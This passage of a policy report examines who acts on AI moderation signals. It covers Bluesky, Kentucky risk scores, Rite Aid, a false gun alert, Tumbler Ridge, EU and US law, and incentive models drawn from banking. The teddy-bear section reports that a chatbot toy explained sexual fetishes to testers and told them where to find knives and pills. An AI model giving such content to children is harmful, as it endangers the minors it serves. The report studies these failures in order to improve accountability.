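In October 2025, Bluesky began using software to find toxic, off-topic or bad-faith replies and make them less visible. Readers need an extra click to see such replies from people they don't follow. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. This is one of the few published figures on what happened after a company acted on a signal, but it probably overstates the benefit. People can't report a reply they never see, so reports would have fallen to some extent even if the software had hidden replies at random. The figure also doesn't show how many harmless replies lost readers.

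Singh and colleagues tested the whole system, from detection to labelling. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had labelled, which means Bluesky had caught only about 22% of the harmful posts. Majumdar and colleagues found a figure of 12% in the test described earlier. Neither result shows whether a classifier missed the unlabelled posts or flagged them without Bluesky acting, because the public log looks the same in both cases.

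The log also doesn't record what users chose. Bluesky's labels come with default responses, which range from hiding a post to showing it with a small badge, and these apply unless a user changes them. Singh and colleagues could see every label, but not how many users kept the defaults. If most did, Bluesky was still making most of the decisions, even though users had the right to make them.

Users have more obvious control over labels from independent groups. Anyone can run a labeler, an account that attaches labels to other people's posts, but its labels affect only people who subscribe to it. Singh and colleagues note that this limits its reach. Users can also subscribe to community blocklists and automatically stop seeing everyone on them (Sokoto et al., 2026). They then adopt another person's decision along with the signal, much as a deployer does when it blocks whatever OpenAI flags.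 Bluesky also runs separate labelers to comply with the law in certain countries, and users there can't change these labelers' settings. In 2025 these labelers issued only 68 labels in Germany, 31 in Turkey and 16 in Brazil.

Bluesky's example shows AI deployers that a company can buy detection from a provider and still design its own graded responses, but not that this is typical. Bluesky has round-the-clock moderators and a public log of its labels, while a small business that adds a chatbot to its website may have neither.

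### Risk scores in Kentucky's courts

For comparison, a law Kentucky passed in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. After accounting for different trends across regions, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

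The size of the effect in Kentucky is a poor guide to what AI deployers will do, because deciding on someone's liberty is very different from moderating a flagged message, and because the law changed the default as well as requiring judges to use a score. The fading of that effect is more relevant, because the Wikipedia study couldn't test for it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues sampled edits from just after each edition adopted the system, when the flags were still new. The homework app's counsellor might answer every alert in the first month but only a few a year later, especially if most turn out to be false alarms. OpenAI couldn't detect this from the number of requests for scores, which would be the same in both months.

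## Who is responsible when a signal is ignored or wrong?

Suppose the counsellor at the homework business stops reading alerts after a year of false alarms, and an unread alert concerns a student who then comes to serious harm. OpenAI's classifier detected the risk, but OpenAI had left the response to the business. The business set a threshold that produced more alerts than one person could check. The counsellor missed one alert among hundreds. All three contributed to the outcome, and each can reasonably blame someone else.

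This is an example of the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning.

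### Many hands in a supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that responsibility is harder to assign when the people involved work for different companies. If one company makes a whole product, a regulator can hold it to account without finding out which employee made the mistake. But many AI products combine services from several companies, and each company controls only its own part. Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their actions to a body that can impose consequences. This works only if that body is dealing with the right company for each action.

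They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see its supply chain. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with. The provider doesn't know how each customer will use its model, and the customer doesn't know how the provider trained and tested it. They conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably.

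A moderation score extends the horizon a little, but only for the homework business, because OpenAI still doesn't learn whether anyone answered the alert.

Large providers also have more power than their customers, because they barely depend on any single customer, whose product may stop working without them. Cobbe and colleagues say providers use this power to impose terms that let them keep control of the service while disclaiming liability for what happens through it. The contract is therefore a poor guide to who could have prevented a harm. In data protection law, the EU's highest court considers what each company actually influences rather than relying on the contract, and it has held several companies responsible for different parts of the same chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes dividing responsibility for AI according to each party's contribution,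 knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

By that test, OpenAI would answer for how accurate its classifier is and how clearly it explains the scores. The homework business would answer for its thresholds and for what happens after an alert. This seems a sensible division, but it leaves at least four gaps:

- **Nobody requests the signal.** The business never asks for moderation scores, so it has no warning to act on. OpenAI can say that it offered the tool, and the business can say that nothing obliged it to use it.
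- **The signal arrives but nobody acts.** The business saves the scores without reading them, or the counsellor gives up on the alerts.
- **The signal is wrong and somebody acts.** The business suspends a student who was quoting a play. It blames the classifier, and OpenAI replies that it told deployers not to treat scores as automatic blocking decisions.
- **Each side believes the other will act.** The business assumes OpenAI blocks anything dangerous, while OpenAI assumes the business is using the scores.

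The last of these is an easy mistake to make because OpenAI does block some things. A programmer who has seen it refuse a request about dangerous biology could assume that it also stops conversations about self-harm.

### The AI teddy bear

In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland*, which included tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a $99 plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and explained sexual fetishes in detail when testers raised the subject. It told testers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches when it used a Mistral model, which was also available.

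OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales on 24 November, after what it called a full week of review.

It is unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore found two GPT-5.1 models among the options in FoloToy's customer portal. Gizmodo found that the company's website still listed GPT-4o as the model behind its toys. Later that week, AFP found that the website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access, so the headline's claim that it had is an inference from the portal. According to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*,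 PIRG reported in December that the bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light matches.

This case could involve almost any of the gaps. OpenAI said it runs classifiers to detect harmful activity and requires every developer to follow its rules. FoloToy said it had "strengthened and upgraded" its moderation, which suggests it already had some. But outside testers found the problem by talking to the bear, and neither company has published what its own systems detected before PIRG's report. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the conversations or flagged them without anyone following up, or each company may have relied on the other.

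The case also shows a weakness of suspension as a penalty. If FoloToy did move to Coze, OpenAI's suspension changed the supplier of the bear's model but kept the bear off the market for only about a week. Suspension also comes after the fact, and PIRG has since found that providers do little to check developers beforehand. When it signed up for developer access at Google, OpenAI and xAI as a test, it met "no substantive vetting", according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. It also found more than two dozen toys whose sellers claimed to use leading AI models, despite the models' age limits.

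### False matches at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier crimes there. When the software matched a shopper to a watchlist photo, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

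In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of using the system without reasonable precautions. The FTC alleged that many of the matches were wrong. In one five-day period, the software matched a single photo more than 900 times in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photo, which staff uploaded in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Staff followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and turned them away without their prescriptions. The FTC said Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers were especially likely to suffer from these errors.

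Here the signal was wrong, and the FTC held the company that acted on it responsible. Rite Aid's first supplier had stated in its contract that it did not guarantee accuracy or accept responsibility for misidentification. The FTC cited this disclaimer as a warning that Rite Aid had ignored, since the company never asked whether anyone had tested the software. It also faulted Rite Aid for using blurry photos, barely mentioning false matches in its training, and failing to record how alerts turned out.

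An AI deployer could face similar criticism if it banned people based on scores it had never tested. But Rite Aid disputed the allegations, Progressive Grocer reports, and it settled, so no court ruled on them. The settlement barred the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it uses a similar system after that, it must notify people in writing when it adds them to the system or acts against them, and it must shut the system down if errors create a risk of harm it can't control.

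### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged a student outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, as possibly holding a gun. The student, Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of crisps. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile, reports that police made Allen kneel, then handcuffed and searched him.

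The people responsible for checking the alert had already reached the right decision. The Baltimore Banner gives the school system's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
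| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video. Zooming in on the student's hand could have led someone to miss the text cancelling the alert. Fifteen people received the original alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

The false alarm was only part of the problem, because the cancellation was also a signal, and the principal didn't see that correct signal in time. Investigators couldn't confirm the training that staff had supposedly received, because nobody gave them attendance records. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. These recommendations concern how the school system handles alerts, which seems right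 because false alarms were routine. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police.

Several people had the same signal, and one of them acted without knowing that others had already dealt with it. This is almost the reverse of each side believing the other will act, but the remedy is much the same because everyone needs to know who makes the decision.

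### Tumbler Ridge, where one company did both jobs

Fortune (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed two family members and then five students and an educational assistant at a school. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police. After the ban, the suspect opened a second account (Shankar, 2026, *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*).

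ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, with no separate deployer. OpenAI ran the account, found the violation and chose the response, so none of the gaps between companies could arise. It still made a decision that it now regrets. According to *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026), OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the messages under its new guidelines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

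OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its current process. Automated systems flag accounts, trained staff review them in context, and the most serious cases receive further investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It says its criteria are flexible enough to cover someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time.

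Giving both jobs to one company made it much easier to establish who was responsible. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, knew which company to call, and OpenAI couldn't say that it had expected someone else to contact the police. OpenAI still didn't make the right decision, but it is hard to judge its rule from one case. With a lower threshold for calling the police, OpenAI would also have reported people who posed no danger, and it hasn't said how many. Eby wants a federal duty to report such threats, according to CJDC-TV, and OpenAI has agreed to help work out the details.

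### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties among companies in the supply chain, but it defines "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. The homework business would normally count as a provider under the Act, because it offers an AI system under its own name. A school that used the app would be the deployer. OpenAI is the provider of the general-purpose model that the app runs on.

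Article 26 comes closest to a duty to act on signals. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But these duties don't apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

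Even then, the high-risk rules won't apply to many chatbots. In education, the Act's high-risk list covers tasks such as deciding admissions, marking students' work and watching for cheating, so an app that only helps with homework probably isn't covered.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of this rule because it made customers responsible for training and testing they had no control over, while the company that had done the work faced no obligations. The final text partly addresses this criticism by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.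 Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will supply. Such an agreement could settle who responds to which alerts, though the Act doesn't require this.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act have applied to companies such as OpenAI since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give the businesses that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Neither article requires a provider to warn a deployer about a particular user, or to check what the deployer does with a warning. The articles probably don't cover a separate moderation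 classifier, since it isn't a general-purpose model.

Under the Digital Services Act, responsibility depends on knowledge. Article 6 says that a service that stores content for its users isn't liable for illegal content if it has no "actual knowledge" of it, or if it acts quickly once it does. When someone claims damages, the service can also lose this protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. If the service loses the protection, a court can decide under national law whether it is liable.

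For the harm-reduction forum described earlier, a high moderation score probably doesn't count as knowledge if nobody has read it. Knowledge also has to concern specific illegal content, and OpenAI's categories describe harm under its own policy, not illegality under, say, French law. If a moderator opens a flagged post and sees an obvious criminal threat, the forum probably does have knowledge. Under Article 7, a service doesn't lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, but the knowledge rule may still give it a reason to avoid looking too closely.

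Article 18 goes further by requiring a hosting service to tell the police or courts promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This resembles the duty Eby wants in Canada. It is less clear that Article 18 covers a private conversation with a chatbot, because the Act was written mainly for services that store and share users' content.

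### What US law requires

No general US federal law specifies how deployers must handle risk signals, so injured people mostly rely on negligence claims. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. A risk signal can help show the failure to take reasonable care, because a business that received a clear warning about a student will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

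Establishing a duty may be harder, because US courts generally don't require people to protect others from dangers they didn't create. They make exceptions for special relationships. California's Supreme Court held in Tarasoff (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Courts haven't settled whether an AI company has a comparable relationship with its users.

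Another exception matters more when each side believes the other will act. In many states, someone who takes on the task of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly if people relied on them. If parents rely on the homework business's promise that a counsellor reviews every alert, the business could have a duty it wouldn't otherwise have had. The same might be true of a provider that led deployers to believe it would block self-harm content. OpenAI's documentation says plainly that the scores don't block anything, so a deployer would struggle to make that argument about inline moderation.

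Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that negligence law can deal with risks nobody thought to regulate. But injured people may not be able to find out what went wrong inside the companies, and courts develop the law slowly. Contracts can also determine which company pays, for example if the deployer has agreed to cover the provider's losses.

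Consumer protection law avoids some of these problems because a regulator can bring the case. The FTC considers a practice unfair, and therefore illegal, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits. The FTC based its Rite Aid case on this test and could also apply it to a deployer that ignored alerts about children, but the agency would have to choose to act. In March 2026, senators asked the FTC to look at AI toys. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), also raised possible breaches of COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy.

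### Two laws about receiving a signal

Under two US laws, receiving or using a signal directly creates legal duties. Neither law concerns harm classifiers, but a rule for classifier signals could take a similar form.

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies that make operating systems to ask for a user's age or date of birth when someone sets up a device, and to send apps a signal with one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The app's developer must request this signal when someone downloads and launches the app. The law treats a developer that has received the signal as actually knowing the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless it has its own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong. The state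 can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

AB 1043 works by triggering other laws, such as COPPA, whose duties can depend on whether a company knows that a user is a child. It contains little about how an app should treat a 12-year-old.

The other law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives duties to both the company that supplies a signal and the company that uses it. A credit bureau, like a moderation provider, supplies a score without deciding what happens to the person. A lender that refuses someone credit partly because of a credit report must send an adverse-action notice. The notice gives the score and the main factors behind it, names the bureau, and states that the bureau didn't make the decision. It also explains how to get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The bureau must investigate a dispute, usually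 within 30 days, and correct any errors it finds.

Here is how far similar rules for harm signals would close the four gaps:

| Gap | Rule like AB 1043 | Rule like adverse-action notices |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requests the signal | Closes it, because the deployer must ask | No effect |
| The signal arrives but nobody acts | Removes the excuse of not having looked, but another law has to say what to do | No effect, because nobody has been refused anything |
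| The signal is wrong and somebody acts | Little help, since AB 1043 protects signal providers that make a good-faith effort to comply | The person learns why and can dispute it, but only afterwards |
| Each side believes the other will act | Helps, because the duty clearly falls on the deployer | Little help, because the notice comes only after someone has acted |

AB 1043's approach would be difficult to apply to moderation scores. An age range is a simple fact about a person, even if people sometimes lie about it, whereas a self-harm score of 0.4 is an uncertain estimate about a piece of text. Where harm is rare, most flags may be wrong. If the law treated deployers as knowing that every flag was true, it would often assume they knew of harm that didn't exist. It would also give them good reason to block everything flagged, which would badly damage the harm-reduction forum.

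A better version would require the deployer, for the most serious categories, to request the signal, name someone to review alerts, and respond within a set time. The deployer could still decide that a particular alert was a false alarm. The rule would also need to require the business to provide enough staff, because otherwise it wouldn't have helped the counsellor with too many alerts.

Notices work better for bans and suspensions than for urgent action. A student wrongly suspended by the homework business could use a notice to get the account back. A notice would have done little for Allen, who was already in handcuffs. Notifying someone who is planning an attack could also do harm by revealing that the company had noticed.

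### Should the law regulate deployers directly?

Williams and colleagues give the most detailed account of this choice, but they consider only "downstream developers" who modify another company's model, for example by training it further or building software around it to make it an agent. They leave out businesses that use a model as it is. They worry mainly that a modification could remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities, not that someone might ignore a warning.

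Direct regulation would let authorities act against a dangerous product without waiting for the model's provider to do so. It would also make clear to well-meaning businesses what the law requires of them. FoloToy's case supports the first point, because OpenAI could cut off its own models but had no power over the toy.

The main objection to holding deployers responsible is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Small companies would find compliance hardest, and some might give up or ignore the rules because a regulator couldn't check them all. A deployer may also be unable to find or fix a risk in a model it can't inspect. Cobbe and colleagues also object that rules aimed at the wrong company can shield the one that controls the technology.

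Regulating only the providers keeps the number of regulated companies small, and it could require them to vet customers, which PIRG found several weren't doing. But providers can't foresee everything customers will do. They might respond to regulation by banning useful products or by monitoring and storing far more private conversations, and either would give a few large companies even more power over everyone who builds on their models.

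Williams and colleagues recommend starting with binding rules for providers and voluntary guidance for both providers and downstream developers. They say governments should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some downstream developers if those measures are not enough. This regulation would cover only businesses that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reason to believe they have made it unacceptably dangerous.

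Some of their objections are weaker when the duty is only to respond to a signal. The homework business doesn't need to inspect OpenAI's model to read an alert about a student and call someone. It is also the only company that can reach the student. The cost to small businesses remains a serious concern, so the duty would make most sense for a few severe harms and for products whose users include many children. The provider would also have to publish how often its signals are wrong, because a business can't plan for alerts without knowing how many will be false.

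## What incentives do providers and deployers have to act on harm?

A legal duty to respond to alerts would matter less if companies already had enough reason to respond. They have some, since a deployer that ignores abuse can lose users, and a provider whose model is involved in a scandal can lose customers. But part of the harm falls on people who deal with neither company. Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies weigh these incentives, so most of what this section says about them is predicted from theory. The best measurements of similar incentives come from banking.

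### When other people bear the harm

Suppose a miss does 4 units of damage to a deployer, through lost users and bad publicity, and a wrong block does 1. By the threshold formula, the deployer should act when the probability of harm is above 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. Now suppose each miss also does 16 units of damage to people who don't use the product, such as the targets of harassing messages written with it. If everyone's losses count, the right threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05.

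The gap matters for content whose probability of being harmful is between 0.05 and 0.20. If the deployer gets 1,000 messages that each have a 10% chance of being harmful, it would lose about 900 by blocking them and about 400 by letting them through. It therefore lets them through and is 500 better off, while outsiders lose 1,600. Even if the deployer's scores are perfectly calibrated, its decision can be wrong from everyone else's point of view.

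Wrong blocks can hurt other people too. If each one caused the blocked user a loss of 4 on top of the deployer's loss of 1, the right threshold would be 5 ÷ 25, or 0.20 again. On the harm-reduction forum, users' losses could easily be larger. A law that charged deployers only for misses would push them to block too much.

Liability closes the gap if the deployer expects to pay 16 for each miss. Many victims never sue, so the payments that do occur have to be larger. If only one miss in four leads to a payment, that payment has to be 64. A fine can work the same way. So can a provider's threat to cut off access, though OpenAI bases that threat on breaches of its own policies, not on how much outsiders lost.

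### Deployers too small to pay

These penalties work only if the deployer has something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when it doesn't. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't pay more than they have. If the deployer above could pay only 4 of the 16 that each miss costs outsiders, its threshold would fall to 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11, and larger penalties wouldn't lower it further.

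How much this weakens the incentive depends on the liability rule. Suppose a deployer with $30,000 could pay someone $2,500 a year to check alerts, cutting the yearly chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 4%. The expected harm would fall by $6,000, more than the reviewer costs. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But it can't lose more than its $30,000, so the reviewer saves it at most 6% of that, or $1,800, and it doesn't hire one. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that takes proper care owes nothing, so hiring the reviewer saves it 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and it does hire one. A deployer with less than $25,000 wouldn't hire a reviewer under either rule.

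Shavell found the same pattern in general, with negligence preserving the incentive to take care better than strict liability does as assets shrink. His model treats care as effort rather than spending, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) argues that this assumption affects how the two rules compare.

Governments could require deployers to carry liability insurance. This works well if insurers can see how careful each deployer is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured deployer has no financial reason to take care, and might take less than it would with its own $30,000 at stake. Insurers could use a log of alerts and responses to check how careful a deployer is. Governments could also require deployers to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements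 can shut out small businesses whose activities are worthwhile.

Another remedy is to extend liability to a richer party that can control the one causing harm, in this case the provider, which can set conditions for access and withdraw it. This is probably the strongest economic argument for making providers liable for harm caused by small deployers, although it raises Williams and colleagues' worry that providers would respond by banning useful products or watching everyone more closely. Direct regulation requires precautions in advance, such as a named person to review alerts, so it can work even when a deployer couldn't pay damages, but the regulator has to know which precautions help.

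Loss of access to a provider's models has much the same limit as damages, since it can't cost a deployer more than its business is worth. The loss is smaller if another provider will take the deployer on, as one may have done for FoloToy.

### What providers stand to gain

A provider earns money when deployers send requests, and customers whose harmless requests are blocked may go elsewhere, so it has a commercial reason to leave decisions about ordinary content to deployers. Concern for its reputation gives it a reason to act on harm itself, since headlines about FoloToy's teddy bear also named OpenAI. Legal risk could favor either approach. A provider that keeps more control may be liable for more, but one that hands over control can still be sued if its model produced the harmful text.

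A provider that leaves the blocking decision to the deployer has a reason to flag too much. Suppose the provider loses 4 when it misses harm. If it does the blocking itself, it loses 1 in annoyed customers for each wrong block, so it blocks when the probability of harm is above 0.20. If it only sends a flag, it might lose just 0.1 for a false one, because the deployer does the checking. It then does best to flag when the probability is above 0.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 0.02. The extra flags take up the deployer's reviewers' time or lead to wrong blocks for its users.

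Flagging widely also shifts blame from the provider to the deployer. If harm follows, the provider can point to the flag the deployer ignored. If the deployer blocks someone by mistake, the provider can point to its advice not to treat signals as automatic decisions.

There is no good evidence that providers over-flag deliberately. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Google's service flagged most of the harmless reader comments, but a badly chosen threshold would produce the same result. OpenAI's service missed more than half of the hateful text in one dataset, which seems inconsistent with a policy of flagging everything. A deployer that receives scores can also ignore the provider's flag and set its own threshold, so the incentive to over-flag should matter more when the provider sends only alerts or yes-or-no flags.

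### Crying wolf

Banks have had a version of this problem for decades. They must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and can face large fines if they don't. In 2004, for example, US authorities fined AmSouth Bank $50 million. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how such fines affect the information in the reports.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer, which then looks either suspicious or innocent. The bank decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported the transfer, not what the bank saw, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.

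Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of transfers are money laundering and the bank's examination is right 90% of the time. After examination, a transfer that looks suspicious has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a 1.2% chance. Examining a transfer costs the bank $20, and filing a report costs $50. Government investigations uncover the truth about 41% of reported transfers and 1% of unreported ones.

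| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Below about $32,000 | Doesn't examine transfers, because paying the occasional fine is cheaper |
| About $32,000 to $410,000 | Examines every transfer and reports the suspicious-looking ones |
| Above $410,000 | Reports everything |

If the fine is $410,000, the expected fine for not reporting an innocent-looking transfer is $50, the same as the cost of a report. If the fine is any higher, the bank reports these transfers too, to be safe. The government can then no longer tell which transfers worried the bank, so it has to spread its effort evenly. By the model's formulas, it uncovers about 8% of laundering, the same as it would with no reports, instead of 37%.

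Takáts therefore recommends, counterintuitively, that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful crimes harder, which already makes silence riskier for the bank. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since every needless report makes the others less useful. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to think before filing.

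### Do real banks cry wolf?

Takáts found that US trends fit his model. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of laundering stayed roughly flat. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors might have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as staff moving to terrorism cases after 2001.

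US Treasury officials have since come to a similar view of the reports, acknowledging that the perceived expectation to report every borderline case had "flooded the system with noise", according to PYMNTS. Financial institutions filed about 4.7 million reports in the 2024 fiscal year (Rubenfeld, 2025). In April 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects them, proposed a rule to let institutions concentrate on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026).

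The most careful measurement suggests instead that oversight can increase useful reporting. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks in Italy during 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them. It compared each inspected bank before and after its inspection with similar banks that had no inspection. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterward, mainly where the inspection led to some action against the bank, from a reprimand to a request for a fine. Reports that the authorities rated as high-risk also increased, which suggests that the extra reports weren't mostly worthless. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), also found more reports that were useful to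 investigators and some signs that the banks had become better at screening.

This doesn't refute the model, which predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it. Italy may have been in the range where more pressure helps. An inspection can also teach a bank what to look for, which a fine alone doesn't do. The authorities also didn't choose the banks at random.

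dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy from 2009 to 2012, after a reform that asked banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. They inferred that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence. However, they estimated the banks' standard of evidence from the number of reports relative to recorded crime. A bank that became better at spotting real laundering would also file more reports, and by this measure its standard would seem to have dropped.

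For AI, the model is most relevant to proposals like Eby's, which would require companies to report threats to the police. If the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would have good reason to send the police every angry message. Charging a fee for reporting a threat to someone's life seems hard to defend, so it is probably better to promise not to punish companies that follow a reasonable review process.

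Scores should make the problem less severe, because the model depends on reports being all or nothing. A deployer that receives a 0.1 and a 0.9 can still tell them apart, even if the provider flags both. But the sender has to score honestly. Italian banks rate the risk of each report they file from 1 to 5. In Gara and colleagues' data, the banks rated about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while the authorities gave that rating to about 50%.

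### Reasons not to look

A deployer can also avoid blame by never asking for a signal. The knowledge rule in the Digital Services Act encourages this, because a service that doesn't know about illegal content usually keeps its protection from liability. Suppose the harm-reduction forum can't afford a moderator. If it never requests scores, it loses 4 from a miss. If it requests them, and a staff member opens a flagged post and does nothing, a court might add another 16 to that loss. The scores are worth having only if the forum can act on what it finds, so the rule may be harder on a deployer that looks for harm but doesn't act than on one that never looks.

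EU law used to give hosts another reason to be cautious. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the EU's highest court made the protection depend on whether a service played a "neutral" or an "active" role. A service might therefore have worried that searching its users' content would make it look active.

Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 7 DSA*, addresses that worry by preventing a service from losing protection "solely because" it looks for illegal content "in good faith and in a diligent manner". So the forum can scan every post without giving up its protection. But if a moderator then finds a criminal threat, Article 7 doesn't excuse the forum for leaving it up. A business with no reviewers may care more about that risk than about the risk of searching. A deployer that collected scores for a year and never read them also probably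 couldn't call itself diligent.

Article 7 protects services that carry or store what users provide, so it offers little to the homework business. An app whose own model writes the harmful answer may have no such protection to lose. In a US negligence case, a saved warning could be used as evidence against the business, which gives a badly run business a reason not to save warnings.

Knowledge of harm can also protect a deployer, which is why the advice in the *New feature* thread is to log moderation results. How often deployers avoid signals of harm for legal reasons is unknown and would be hard to find out, because a company that avoids them deliberately looks the same as one that never thought about them.

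### Suspending everyone for one user

OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions give deployers an incentive to send safety identifiers. Without these identifiers, all 10,000 users of a security-training app could lose access for a week because one person tried to write malware. OpenAI tells deployers that identifiers "reduce the chance that one user's misuse disrupts access".

This incentive avoids part of the problem with small deployers, because OpenAI doesn't have to sue anyone or prove what the harm cost, and even a business with no savings wants to stay online. It should work best on deployers with many users and no easy alternative to OpenAI.

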